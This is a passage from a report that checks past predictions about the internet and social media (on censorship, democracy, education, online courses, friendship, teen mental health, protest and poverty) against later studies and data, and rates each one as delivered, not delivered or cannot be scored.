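Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, also assesses online freedom each year. Its *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) reports that internet freedom fell for the 16th year in a row and that China remained among the worst environments. Iran imposed the longest nationwide shutdown recorded in these assessments. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that only 9.1 per cent of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates as free online. Barlow's and Clinton's forecasts both score "not delivered".

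Censorship can work even when people are able to get around it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, giving a random group free software to bypass the government's blocks. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers also paid students for answering quiz questions about foreign news, the students began reading it, continued after the payments stopped, and became more critical of the government. Clinton had assumed that people would look for forbidden information once they had a connection, but access alone was not enough for most of these students.

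The number of countries Freedom House rates as free rose from 72 in 1993 to 89 in 2005 and was about the same twenty years later. But Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reports that global freedom declined in 2025 for the 20th year running, falling in 54 countries and rising in 35. Since 2005, 19 countries have fallen from "partly free" to "not free".

Democracy advanced until 2005, when only about a sixth of the world's people were online, and retreated as that share rose to about three-quarters in 2025. This timing alone doesn't show that the internet caused the retreat. Freedom House mainly blames coups, wars, elected leaders who attacked democratic institutions, and harsher repression by authoritarian governments. Many of the gains before 2005 came from the collapse of communism. The ratings are also expert judgements, and they can't show what would have happened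 without the internet. In 2026 internet freedom improved strongly in places where repressive leaders had lost power, including Bangladesh, which suggests that politics shapes the internet at least as much as the internet shapes politics.

### Mobile internet and confidence in government

Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya provided better evidence of cause and effect in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021). They combined maps of where 3G, the first mobile service fast enough for ordinary web browsing, was available with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Because 3G reached regions at different times, they could compare regions within the same country. As a check, they used lightning frequency, since lightning damages equipment and slows network construction.

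After 3G arrived, people became less likely to approve of their government, but only where the government did not censor the internet. The effect was larger where the government censored newspapers and television. Part of the reason was that when a corruption scandal broke, people in regions with 3G were more aware of the corruption. This is close to what the optimists had hoped for, because citizens need to know about corruption to hold a government to account for it.

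The effects on elections were less welcome to most of those optimists. In Europe, the spread of 3G over about a decade reduced governing parties' share of the vote by between 4 and 5 percentage points. Populist parties gained, while other opposition parties did not. Whether this harmed democracy depends partly on one's view of the populists, but it was not the new Athenian age that had been predicted.

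Studies of turnout are also discouraging. In Germany, homes more than 4.2 kilometres from a telephone exchange could not get early broadband over the existing copper wires. Oliver Falck, Robert Gold and Stephan Heblich used this limit in *E-lections* (2014) and found that broadband lowered turnout. In *Politics 2.0* (2018), Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and Francesco Sobbrio found that broadband also lowered turnout in Italy until 2008. The effect reversed in 2013, when the Five Star Movement, which had organised online, drew disaffected voters back.

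Gore's forecast of much greater participation therefore scores "not delivered", as does the St. Louis reporter's. Turnout in the 2020 American presidential election was the highest in over a century, but postal voting and fierce partisanship are more likely causes than the internet. A lenient scorer could choose "delivered late or in part" because people learned about corruption through 3G.

### What experts expected of 2020

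Pew Research Center and Elon University began asking experts about the internet's future in 2004. In several rounds, the experts chose between two opposite statements about 2020 and explained their choice. Because the organisers wrote the statements, these forecasts are more specific than most in the press.

According to Pew Research Center's *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future* (2010), the participants were volunteers, some of whom the organisers had found by searching documents from 1990 to 1995 for people who had made predictions about the internet. The organisers cared more about the written answers than the votes, and many participants who voted for one statement wrote that both would come partly true. The 81 per cent agreement therefore describes only the people who took part, not experts in general, and it does not show how likely any of them thought the outcome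 was.

#### Intelligence

In the winter of 2009–10, survey participants chose between two statements about the internet's effect by 2020. The first was that it had enhanced human intelligence, because people with more information "become smarter and make better choices". The second was that it had not, and might be lowering the IQs of heavy users. eWeek reported that 81 per cent of the 371 experts who regularly took part chose the hopeful statement. Anderson and Rainie's *Does Google Make Us Stupid?* reported a figure of 76 per cent among all 895 participants.

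Their comments were more mixed than the votes. David Ellis of York University in Toronto thought strong students would use Google creatively, while others would rely on it instead of thinking for themselves. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, warned that bad information often crowded out good.

The second statement mentioned IQ, so test scores are a fair measure. Fifteen-year-olds in rich countries did no better in the OECD's tests of reading, mathematics and science in 2018 than in the early 2000s. The OECD also compared adult literacy in its surveys of 2011–12 and 2022–23 for the countries that took part early on, and found significant gains only in Finland and Denmark. Ageing, migration and the pandemic could have hidden some benefit from the internet. *ICT and Education* (2015), by Benjamin Faber, Rosa Sanchis-Guarner and Felix Weinhardt, tested for a benefit more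 directly. It compared English pupils on either side of the invisible boundaries between telephone exchanges, where neighbours could have very different broadband speeds, and found no effect on test scores.

The claim that people would become smarter is scored "not delivered", though a study of faster connections can't show how people would have fared without the internet. The claim that people would make better choices "cannot be scored" because nobody said which choices would improve.

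#### Institutions

In the same round, 72 per cent of respondents expected online cooperation to make governments, businesses and charities "significantly more efficient and responsive", while 26 per cent expected them to keep working as they had in the twentieth century. Pew Research Center noted that many in the majority doubted the change would come by 2020, and that they generally expected businesses to change faster than public agencies.

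An Indian experiment shows why efficiency and responsiveness need separate scores. In *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (2020), Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a public employment scheme that replaced advance funding with payments triggered by electronic invoices. Spending fell by 24 per cent with no fall in employment, which suggests that officials were stealing less. But the government also became less responsive to workers, who waited longer for their wages.

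We rate the statement's claim about efficiency "delivered late or in part", because online tax returns and applications have also saved many people time. Its claim about responsiveness "cannot be scored", because no measure of responsiveness covers all the institutions in the statement.

#### Tolerance

Experts were not always hopeful. In the 2007–08 round, 578 experts considered a prediction that tolerance would have "advanced significantly due in great part to the Internet", with less violence, less sectarian strife and fewer hate crimes. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III* reports that 56 per cent disagreed and 32 per cent agreed. The sceptics thought that people, including extremists, would use the internet to find others like themselves. Philip Lu of Wells Fargo expected it to connect people whose extreme views would otherwise have left them isolated.

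By the statement's own measures, the sceptics were mostly right. The FBI recorded 7,624 hate crime incidents in the United States in 2007 and 8,263 in 2020, although police reporting is patchy. The number of armed conflicts involving a state rose from about 35 to 56, according to Uppsala University's conflict data programme. Some attitudes became more tolerant. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who said society should accept homosexuality rose from 49 per cent in 2007 to 72 per cent in 2019. Nobody has shown that the internet was a main cause, and this report rates the broad claim "not delivered".

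#### Technology firms and governments

Pew Research Center's *The Future of Corporate Responsibility* reports that in 2011, 51 per cent of 1,021 participants chose a future in which technology firms based in democracies would be "expected to abide by a set of norms" protecting citizens from their own governments. In that future, a firm that blocked protesters' internet access for an authoritarian regime would face significant penalties in other markets. Another 39 per cent chose one in which firms would make themselves less useful to dissidents. The report adds that many in the first group were expressing a hope and that a significant number expected the second outcome, so the participants' real forecast was probably pessimistic.

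Norms did appear, such as the principles on business and human rights that the United Nations endorsed in 2011, but these principles carried no penalties. In 2017 Apple removed apps that help users evade censorship from its Chinese store at the government's demand, and continued to sell phones everywhere else. The campaign group Access Now counted 213 internet shutdowns in 33 countries in 2019. Governments usually carry out shutdowns through orders to network operators. The claim scores "not delivered".

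### The organisers' own review

In December 2020 Elon University and Pew Research Center looked back at eight items from these rounds and concluded that many forecasts were "on the mark", which is generous. The majority was clearly right about tolerance and largely right that English would not displace other languages online, and in both cases it had rejected the change the organisers described. There is also a good case that it was right about the blurring of work and personal time. Elon and Pew acknowledged that virtual reality had not spread as the majority expected and that neither future described for technology firms had come about.

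The item on mobile access shows how a loose reading can make a forecast look accurate. In 2005–06, 56 per cent agreed that by 2020 mobile communication would be available "to anyone anywhere on the globe at an extremely low cost". The web version of the review, Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020), reports that 93 per cent of people lived within reach of a 3G network or better. But only 53.6 per cent used the internet in 2019, and a gigabyte of mobile data cost an average of $75.20 in Zimbabwe. The review nevertheless credits Louis Nauges, a French internet strategist, with anticipating mobile connectivity well, although Nauges had predicted that most mobile networks would provide at least one gigabit per second "anywhere, anytime" by 2020. The global average that year was under 50 megabits per second, about a twentieth of the predicted speed.

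The review gives no clear verdict on the two most popular hopes. It calls intelligence a "nebulous" concept, although the organisers had asked about it. It says that government responsiveness had risen in most countries, but doesn't name the measure, and then adds that most Americans doubted that their politicians were responsive. It also makes small errors, dating the question on institutions to 2005–06 in one place and 2009–10 in another, and giving 34 per cent instead of 39 for the pessimistic view of technology firms.

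The choice of people to interview probably also made the forecasts look more accurate than they were, since several of the nine had been sceptics who turned out to be right. But Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued in 2009 that technology was making people smarter, admitted to the organisers that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, and said that most of his colleagues had too. At least one participant, Larry Press of California State University, did anticipate it, writing in 2010 that changes in emotion and personality would probably be more marked than changes in intelligence. A reader of the canvassing at the time would have had little reason to pick his answer out of hundreds.

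### Connected classrooms and laptops in Peru

Many of the predictions in the Elon collection were about schools. The film director George Lucas wanted a telephone line in every classroom so that pupils could reach experts around the world, and Senator Bob Kerrey saw the information superhighway as the way to achieve "educational excellence in America". Gore imagined a child exploring the Library of Congress every afternoon if the country built the necessary networks.

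The share of American public school classrooms with internet access rose from 3 per cent in 1994 to 77 per cent in 2000, helped by a federal subsidy. *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools* (Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan, 2006) found that the subsidy gave California about two-thirds more connected classrooms than it would otherwise have had, but found no effect on test scores. Kerrey's forecast therefore scores "not delivered", at least if test scores measure excellence. Gore's forecast scores "delivered late or in part", because a child can now explore millions of the Library's items from home, but much of the collection is still not online.

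In 2005 Negroponte, whose guess of a billion internet users by 2000 had been far too high, launched One Laptop per Child to supply poorer countries with sturdy laptops for about $100 each. He called it "an education project, not a laptop project". Peru became the largest buyer. *Technology and Child Development* (2017), by Julian Cristia, Pablo Ibarrarán and colleagues, reported a randomised trial in 318 rural primary schools there. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used them a good deal. After about 15 months they were no better at mathematics or language than children in the control schools. There was some evidence of better general reasoning, but it was inconclusive.

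*Laptops in the Long Run*, by Santiago Cueto, Diether Beuermann and colleagues, used ten years of records from 531 rural schools in the experiment to check whether benefits appeared later. It found no significant effect on school performance, on whether pupils finished secondary school or on whether they went to university. The pupils were better at using computers, but their teachers made little use of the laptops in class.

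Few of these villages had internet access, so the trial mainly tested laptops. *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* (2019), by Ofer Malamud, Cueto and colleagues, describes a separate experiment in Lima. Some children received laptops and fast internet at home, some received only laptops, and some received neither. Internet access made children better at using the internet but had no significant effect on their reading, mathematics or school grades.

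Negroponte's forecast for One Laptop per Child scores "not delivered". Supporters of the project could reply that schools never trained their teachers properly, but he had argued that children would largely teach themselves, so his forecast did not depend on teacher training.

### Online courses after 2012

In the autumn of 2011, about 160,000 people signed up for a free online Stanford course on artificial intelligence. Sebastian Thrun, one of its teachers, then founded the company Udacity and told *Wired* in 2012 that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would provide higher education. That forecast can't be checked until 2062, and it is hard to see why having so few institutions would be a benefit. Daphne Koller, a co-founder of the rival company Coursera, promised a clearer benefit in a talk the same year. She hoped that free courses from the best universities would let anyone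 with ability and motivation gain the skills for a better life.

Coursera had more than 100 million registered users by 2022, but few people finished the online courses they signed up for. *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), by Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente, examined 12.67 million registrations for courses that Harvard and MIT offered between 2012 and 2018. It reported that only 3.13 per cent of participants completed their courses in 2017–18, a lower rate than a few years earlier, and that most learners never came back after their first year.

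Such figures make the courses look worse than they were, because registering is free and takes a minute, and about half of those who registered never opened the course. Among people who paid for a certificate, 46 per cent finished in 2017–18. A more serious problem for Koller's forecast is that American participants tended to come from richer and better-educated neighbourhoods, as John Hansen and Reich found in *Democratizing Education?* (2015). They also found that, among young participants, those with better-educated parents were more likely to earn a certificate.

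Online teaching worked better when it led to an ordinary degree. In 2014 the Georgia Institute of Technology began an online master's in computer science for about $7,000, far below the usual price. *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (2019), by Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais, compared applicants just above and just below the grade cutoff for admission. Those who narrowly missed a place mostly did not enrol elsewhere, so the programme was reaching people who would otherwise have gone without. The paper estimated that the programme could raise the number of Americans earning master's degrees in computer science by about 7 per cent. Koller's forecast scores "delivered late or in part".

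### Verdicts on the political and educational forecasts

| Claim | Forecaster | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship of the internet would be impossible | Barlow, 1993–95 | Many governments censor it effectively | Not delivered |
| Schools would reach "educational excellence" | Kerrey, 1993–95 | Classrooms got connections, but test scores showed no gain | Not delivered |
| A child could explore the Library of Congress from home | Gore, 1993–95 | Millions of items are online, but much of the collection is not | Delivered late or in part |
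| Citizens would take a much greater part in decisions | Gore, 1994 | Mobile internet exposed corruption, but early broadband lowered turnout | Not delivered |
| Families and friends would overcome distance | Gore, 1994 | Calls abroad became almost free | Delivered |
| China would fail to control the internet, and liberty would spread | Clinton, 2000 | China's controls held | Not delivered |
| Laptops would improve poor children's education | Negroponte, 2005 | Trials in Peru found better computer skills but no academic gains | Not delivered |
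| Tolerance would advance greatly | 32 per cent of experts, 2007–08 | Some attitudes softened, but conflicts and recorded hate crimes rose | Not delivered |
| People would become smarter | 81 per cent of regular participants, 2009–10 | Test scores stagnated | Not delivered |
| People would make better choices | The same participants | Nobody said which choices | Cannot be scored |
| Institutions would become more efficient | 72 per cent of participants, 2009–10 | Online services saved time and money in places | Delivered late or in part |
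| Institutions would become more responsive | The same participants | No adequate measure exists | Cannot be scored |
| Firms that helped regimes silence protesters would face penalties | 51 per cent of participants, 2011 | Norms appeared without penalties | Not delivered |
| Free courses would give anyone the skills for a better life | Koller, 2012 | Few people finished, and many of them were already well off | Delivered late or in part |

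## Social media from 2004 and the promise of connection and political freedom

Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other colleges and opened to the general public in September 2006. By 2021 more than half of the world's people had a social media account, and the average user spent about two and a half hours a day on social media, according to *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022). Its promoters promised closer friendships as well as the better-informed audience that promoters of radio and television had mostly promised. For a few years around 2011, many people also expected the platforms to bring down dictators.

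### Friendships

The 2009–10 Pew and Elon canvassing that asked whether the internet would make people smarter also asked about their social lives. *The future of social relations* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) reports that 85 per cent of the 895 participants expected to look back in 2020 on their "personal friendships, marriage, and other relationships" and see the internet as mostly a positive force, while 14 per cent expected to see a mostly negative one. Anderson and Rainie were not surprised, since technology experts tend to like technology and half of the participants had been online since 1992 or earlier.

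The participants' comments were more guarded than their votes. People on both sides expected time online to displace time with friends and family, and some worried about shallow relationships and lost privacy. Robert Cannon, a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, thought the question would fade. Datamation quotes his comparison with the telephone, which nobody suspects of being "an alienating social force". He was wrong that the question would fade, because people worry about it far more now than they did in 2010.

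This forecast was about the forecasters' own lives, which is unusual for an effect forecast, so their opinion is a reasonable measure. The organisers' 2020 review did not cover this item, but Pew had asked American internet users a similar question in 2018. About 88 per cent said the internet had been mostly good for them personally, and 70 per cent said it had been mostly good for society. The forecast scores "delivered". The participants had also agreed that this would "only grow more true", which cannot be scored because it has no end date, although the personal figure had fallen slightly from 90 per cent in 2014.

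That question covered email, video calls and everything else online. Americans were much less positive about social media alone. In July 2020, 64 per cent told Pew that it had a mostly negative effect on the way things were going in the country, and 10 per cent said the effect was mostly positive.

Mark Zuckerberg made a stronger claim about friendship in February 2012, in a letter to investors that accompanied Facebook's plan to sell shares to the public. He wrote in *Facebook IPO* (Zuckerberg, 2012) that more sharing would create "a greater number of stronger relationships between people". He had an obvious stake in this forecast and didn't say when it would come true.

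The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness reports that the time Americans spent with friends in person fell from about an hour a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020. The pandemic caused part of that fall, and another part came before most people had a social media account. An experiment gives better evidence about the cause. People who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks spent more time with friends and family offline. Zuckerberg's claim scores "not delivered", though it was probably true for many people with relatives abroad.

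### Paying people to leave

Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow published that experiment in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They recruited American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much each would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. They then randomly chose some of the 1,661 people who would accept $102 or less and paid them to deactivate.

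In one experiment, people who left Facebook for four weeks gained about an hour a day. Their self-reported well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. They also knew less about the news. After the four weeks, they used Facebook over a fifth less than the control group, which suggests that some of them had been using it more than they wanted to.

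Two much larger experiments before the 2020 presidential election found smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These effects are small, and because about 35,000 people took part, they are estimated fairly precisely. Effects may be larger in some groups, since the Instagram improvement seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

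Trials like these are limited because participants know they have left social media, and the payment itself may cheer them up. Participants also leave alone, while their friends stay.

Braghieri and colleagues avoided both problems by studying what happened when Facebook reached a whole college. They combined the staggered dates of its arrival at 775 American colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of students' health. After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. They calculate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 per cent, and is a little over a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

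The harm was greatest among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus or were not in a fraternity or sorority. Students also came to believe that their classmates drank more, though their own drinking did not change. Both results suggest that Facebook made some students feel that everyone else was having a better time.

The selective colleges that got Facebook first may already have been changing differently from the rest. Braghieri and colleagues still found harm when they allowed each group of colleges its own trend, and when they compared students at the same college who had had Facebook for different lengths of time. A harder problem is that the Facebook of 2005 is a poor guide to today's platforms. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) notes that it had profiles and friends but no content feed or general photo sharing.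 A modern video feed could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Users who wish the platform did not exist

If leaving Facebook makes people slightly happier, it is odd that they want $100 to do it. They may be addicted, or mistaken about what is good for them. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth suggested in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (first appeared in 2023) that people may instead use a platform mainly because everyone else does.

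Researchers studying free online services usually ask people how much money they would need to give up a service, such as Instagram for a month in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025). The researchers carry out some of the choices, so anyone who exaggerates the amount may miss out on an offer they would have liked.

Bursztyn and his colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students the usual question, how much money they would want to leave a platform on their own, and then a new one, about everyone taking part at their university leaving together. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while the others stayed, but they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

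The two answers use different baselines:

usual surplus = (I use it, others use it) − (I leave, others use it) = $59

value of the platform = (I use it, others use it) − (nobody uses it) = −$28

The difference between the two figures is the cost of being the only one to leave, which is $87 for TikTok and $57 for Instagram. The average student was worse off because TikTok existed, but would have been even worse off if they alone had left. Students with no account would have paid $67 for others to leave TikTok, which supports this reading. By this measure, 64 per cent of TikTok's active users and 48 per cent of Instagram's were worse off because the platform existed.

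Consumer surplus estimates for a social network therefore include the harm the network does to anyone who leaves it, so a platform that made outsiders more miserable would appear to be worth more. A scorer should not count the $48 a month that users wanted for giving up Facebook as a benefit without knowing what they would pay for everyone to leave. The problem is much smaller for search engines and maps, which accounted for most of the total surplus estimated for free services, because a person without a search engine doesn't suffer much from other people's searches.

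The study's participants were college students, who may care more than most people about being left out. Few of them have seen a whole university leave a platform, so their answers about it are partly guesses. Some may also say they wish TikTok did not exist because it sounds sensible. But the gap between the two answers is so large that a better survey probably wouldn't eliminate it.

### The dispute over teenagers

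Most of these studies covered adults, but the fiercest debate is about children. Depression rates among American teenagers began to rise sharply in the early 2010s, as smartphones spread. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that phones and social media were a main cause, especially for girls. He cited the timing and experiments in which people cut back their use, and argued that trials of individuals miss effects on whole groups.

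Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in *Nature* that the studies mostly show correlations, and that unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had found in 2019, from surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents, that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2024 that the research did not support the claim that social media had changed the health of adolescents as a whole.

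Newer studies follow the same children for several years to test whether heavy use or low mood comes first, but their results conflict. Jason Nagata and colleagues reported in 2025, from a study of almost 12,000 American children, that when a child's social media use increased, the child had more symptoms of depression a year later. Earlier symptoms did not predict more use, which counts against Odgers's explanation. But a study of about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester, published in the *Journal of Public Health*, found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the following year.

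Both studies relied on children's own estimates of their use, and neither could rule out a third cause, such as trouble at home. The Manchester result makes it unlikely that extra hours have a large effect on the average pupil. It is weaker evidence about children who come across something terrible online, or about a class in which everyone has a phone.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the largest social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator said in January 2026 that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using the platforms, because children can open new accounts with a false age and one child may have had several. The official evaluation is following more than 4,000 children and their families for at least two years, so full results cannot come before late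 2027. It will also lack a comparison group of Australian children, because the law applies nationwide.

Orben and her colleagues have designed a school trial in Bradford, England, that can supply the missing comparison. It limits social media for whole year groups, so that friends cut back together. Many of Bursztyn's students wanted something close to this. The best current reading is that social media does modest harm to the average young user and probably more to some girls and young women, and that nobody knows how much a generation would gain if it gave up the platforms together.

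### Forecasts of liberation before the Arab Spring

In June 2009 huge crowds in Iran protested against what they believed was a stolen election, and many Western commentators gave the credit to Twitter. The best-known optimist was Clay Shirky, a professor of new media at New York University. In *The net advantage*, written later that year, Shirky relied on a theory of "information cascades" that the political scientist Susanne Lohmann had used to explain the fall of East Germany's government:

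1. A small group protests in public.
2. If the government does little, people who had stayed at home learn that protesting is fairly safe and that others share their anger.
3. Some of them join the next protest, which tells still more people the same thing.
4. If the government cracks down late, it may win, but at a high cost to its legitimacy.

Phones and social networks should speed up each step, because everyone can see who turned out and what the police did. A government could shut the networks down, but a modern economy needs them. Shirky therefore expected a "net advantage for insurrection" in authoritarian countries, at least in some cases, and called Tehran "a key test".

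Evgeny Morozov had made the opposite case in *How dictators watch us on the web* (2009). Morozov, who is from Belarus, had worked on Western-funded projects to promote democracy through blogs, but came to think the projects were doing harm. In 2006 young people in Minsk used a blogging site to arrange small protests where they only ate ice cream. The police read the same site, sometimes arrived first, and identified the protesters from photographs they had taken themselves. Most onlookers then "went searching for higher fences".

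He also argued that governments could use the web for propaganda, that most people preferred gossip to politics, and that nationalists and extremists would organise online as well as democrats did. Online enthusiasm also did not reliably produce a crowd. One group used Facebook to bring out huge numbers of people to protest against Colombia's FARC guerrillas. When it tried the same methods against Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, it hoped for 50 million people but only a few thousand came.

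Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, took a middle position. His *Liberation Technology* (2010) described phones and social networks as tools that democrats and dictators were competing to master, and recalled that people had once expected the telegraph to bring peace. He concluded that people and organisations would decide who won. But he also wrote that the internet had created the awareness and ability to mobilise "that will eventually bring down autocracy in Iran". That forecast cannot be scored because it has no deadline.

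Diamond's forecast for Malaysia was more cautious and more accurate. He thought the country was possibly closer to a democratic breakthrough than at any time in four decades, partly because the online newspaper Malaysiakini reported scandals that the official press ignored. In 2018, the ruling coalition lost power for the first time since independence. Diamond had said that politics would be the main cause of any such change, and a huge corruption scandal and a split in the ruling party support that view.

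### Egypt and after

Protesters forced out Tunisia's president in January 2011 and Egypt's in February. Wael Ghonim, a Google manager, had set up a Facebook page that helped start the Egyptian protests. The day before Egypt's president resigned, Weintraub (2011), in *Google Executive calls Egypt Revolution 2.0*, quoted Ghonim as saying, "If you want to free a society give them Internet access". Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson later surveyed about 1,000 people who had joined the protests in Cairo and found that social media users were more likely to have come on the first day, when protesting was most dangerous.

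Egypt's army removed the elected president in 2013, and the general who led the takeover, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, still rules. Libya, Syria and Yemen fell into civil war. Tunisia became a democracy for about a decade, until its president suspended parliament in 2021. Fanack quotes Ghonim as saying of his own forecast, "I was wrong." The forecast scores "not delivered".

Social media does help to bring people out to protest, so the forecasters were right about that one step towards political freedom. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova showed this in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), using the Russian network VK. VK's first users included its founder's fellow students in St Petersburg, and it spread early to the towns they happened to come from. In 2011, a town with 10 per cent more VK users was 4.6 per cent more likely to have a protest and had 19 per cent more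 protesters. Leopoldo Fergusson and Carlos Molina found a similar effect worldwide as Facebook became available in new languages.

But VK did not reduce support for the government, which was, if anything, higher where more people used the network. VK seems to have helped people who were already angry to find each other, as Shirky's account of coordination would predict. It also helped others find each other. Braghieri and colleagues cite two further studies in which the spread of VK in Russia and of Twitter elsewhere led to more hate crimes, as Morozov might have expected.

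As protest grew, it succeeded less often. Erica Chenoweth, who keeps records of mass nonviolent campaigns against governments, found in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that about 65 per cent of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent after 2010. Governments learned to watch and divide their opponents online. Chenoweth also suggests that movements which can gather a crowd in days skip building an organisation, so they have little to fall back on when the police respond.

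Shirky's forecast of a net advantage therefore scores "not delivered". It is a close call, since he said "in some cases", and Tunisia and Egypt were two. He had become more cautious by the time the Egyptian protests began. In *The Political Power of Social Media* (2011), he wrote that the main benefit would be a stronger civil society, with change "measured in years and decades rather than weeks or months". This later forecast is more plausible, but it can't be scored because it gives no measure of success and fewer than two decades have passed.

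Morozov has the better record, though not a perfect one. He wrote that the old methods of blocking websites no longer worked, but those methods still keep most people in China away from forbidden news. He also advised looking for change among activists who had barely heard of Facebook, but 14 months later a Facebook page helped to fill Tahrir Square.

### Accountable government and political division

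In his letter, Zuckerberg promised "more accountability for officials" and said governments would become more responsive to their people over time. He also expected pro-internet leaders to emerge "across all countries" and fight for people's right to share information.

Social media has increased accountability in some local cases. Enikolopov, Petrova and Konstantin Sonin found that when the Russian activist Alexei Navalny blogged about corruption in state-controlled companies, their share prices fell, and the posts were associated with more changes of management. Mobile internet also made people more aware of corruption scandals. But Navalny died in prison in 2024, and Freedom House has recorded a decline in global freedom in every year since Zuckerberg wrote. Both forecasts score "not delivered", though a lenient scorer could give the first one partial credit.

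Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald and colleagues reviewed 496 studies in *A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence on Digital Media and Democracy* (2023). Digital media use was associated with more political participation and knowledge, often in autocracies and new democracies. It was also associated with less trust in institutions, more populism and more polarisation, especially in established democracies. Lower trust is not always bad, since some governments don't deserve to be trusted. Most of the studies show only correlations, but the causal studies found effects in broadly the same directions.

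The letter also said that Facebook would expose people to more diverse perspectives and give them a better understanding of others. Brendan Nyhan, Jaime Settle and colleagues found that in 2020 the median American user got about half of what they saw on Facebook from politically like-minded sources and about 15 per cent from sources on the other side. People who left Facebook in the 2018 experiment learned less news and did not make up the loss elsewhere, so users probably would not have seen some of that 15 per cent without Facebook. The rating for the claim about exposure is "delivered late or in part".

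Whether exposure led to understanding is another matter. In 2018, leaving Facebook brought people's views on political issues closer together, by 0.16 standard deviations, though it did not clearly change how they felt about the other party. The experiments of 2020, which academics ran jointly with Facebook's owner, Meta, found almost nothing:

- About 35,000 people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks or one. Leaving for longer had close to no effect on polarisation, turnout or trust in the election.
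- Tens of thousands of users saw posts in order of time, instead of an order chosen by an algorithm, for three months. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.
- Some 23,000 Facebook users saw about a third less from like-minded sources for three months. Their attitudes did not change either.

These are strong experiments, but they covered a few weeks or months of an election in which most people had already made up their minds. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed during the study to reduce misinformation, so the comparison group did not see the usual Facebook.

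Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported that showing about 1,250 users fewer hostile or antidemocratic posts for ten days warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues, reported that switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. People had followed new accounts while it was on and kept following them afterwards. If this is generally true, experiments that remove an algorithm, as Meta's did, will understate its past effects. The claim about understanding scores "not delivered", since the results range from no effect to some harm.

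### Jobs and poverty

In 2014 Facebook was promoting Internet.org, a partnership to bring cheap internet access to poorer countries, and it commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to estimate the benefits. Deloitte's *Value of connectivity* put them at $2.2 trillion in additional GDP, more than 140 million new jobs, and 160 million people lifted out of extreme poverty. A similar study for Facebook by PwC, *Global internet inclusion could lift 500m out of poverty* (2016), estimated $6.7 trillion in additional GDP and 500 million people lifted out of poverty. Both figures were about three times Deloitte's, partly because PwC assumed that everyone in the world would get access.

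Deloitte forecast that the gains would follow if Africa, Latin America, India and the rest of South and East Asia reached the level of internet access that developed countries already had, which was then about three-quarters of the population. Much of Latin America and East Asia has reached that level, but fewer than 40 per cent of people in Africa were online in 2025. PwC's condition is further from being met. The World Economic Forum's *This is how to add $6.7 trillion to the global economy* (2016) put the number of people to be connected at about 4 billion, and more than 2 billion people are still offline. Both forecasts are rated "condition not met".

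The direction of the forecasts was reasonable. Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen found in 2019 that employment rose in parts of Africa when undersea cables brought faster internet. A World Bank team found that mobile broadband in Nigeria cut extreme poverty by about 7 percentage points among households with at least two years of coverage. These gains came from the internet in general, and Facebook did less to spread it than it had hoped. India's regulator effectively banned Facebook's free service in 2016 because it offered only selected websites. Cheap data from an Indian mobile company then brought hundreds of millions of people online.

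### Verdicts on the social media forecasts

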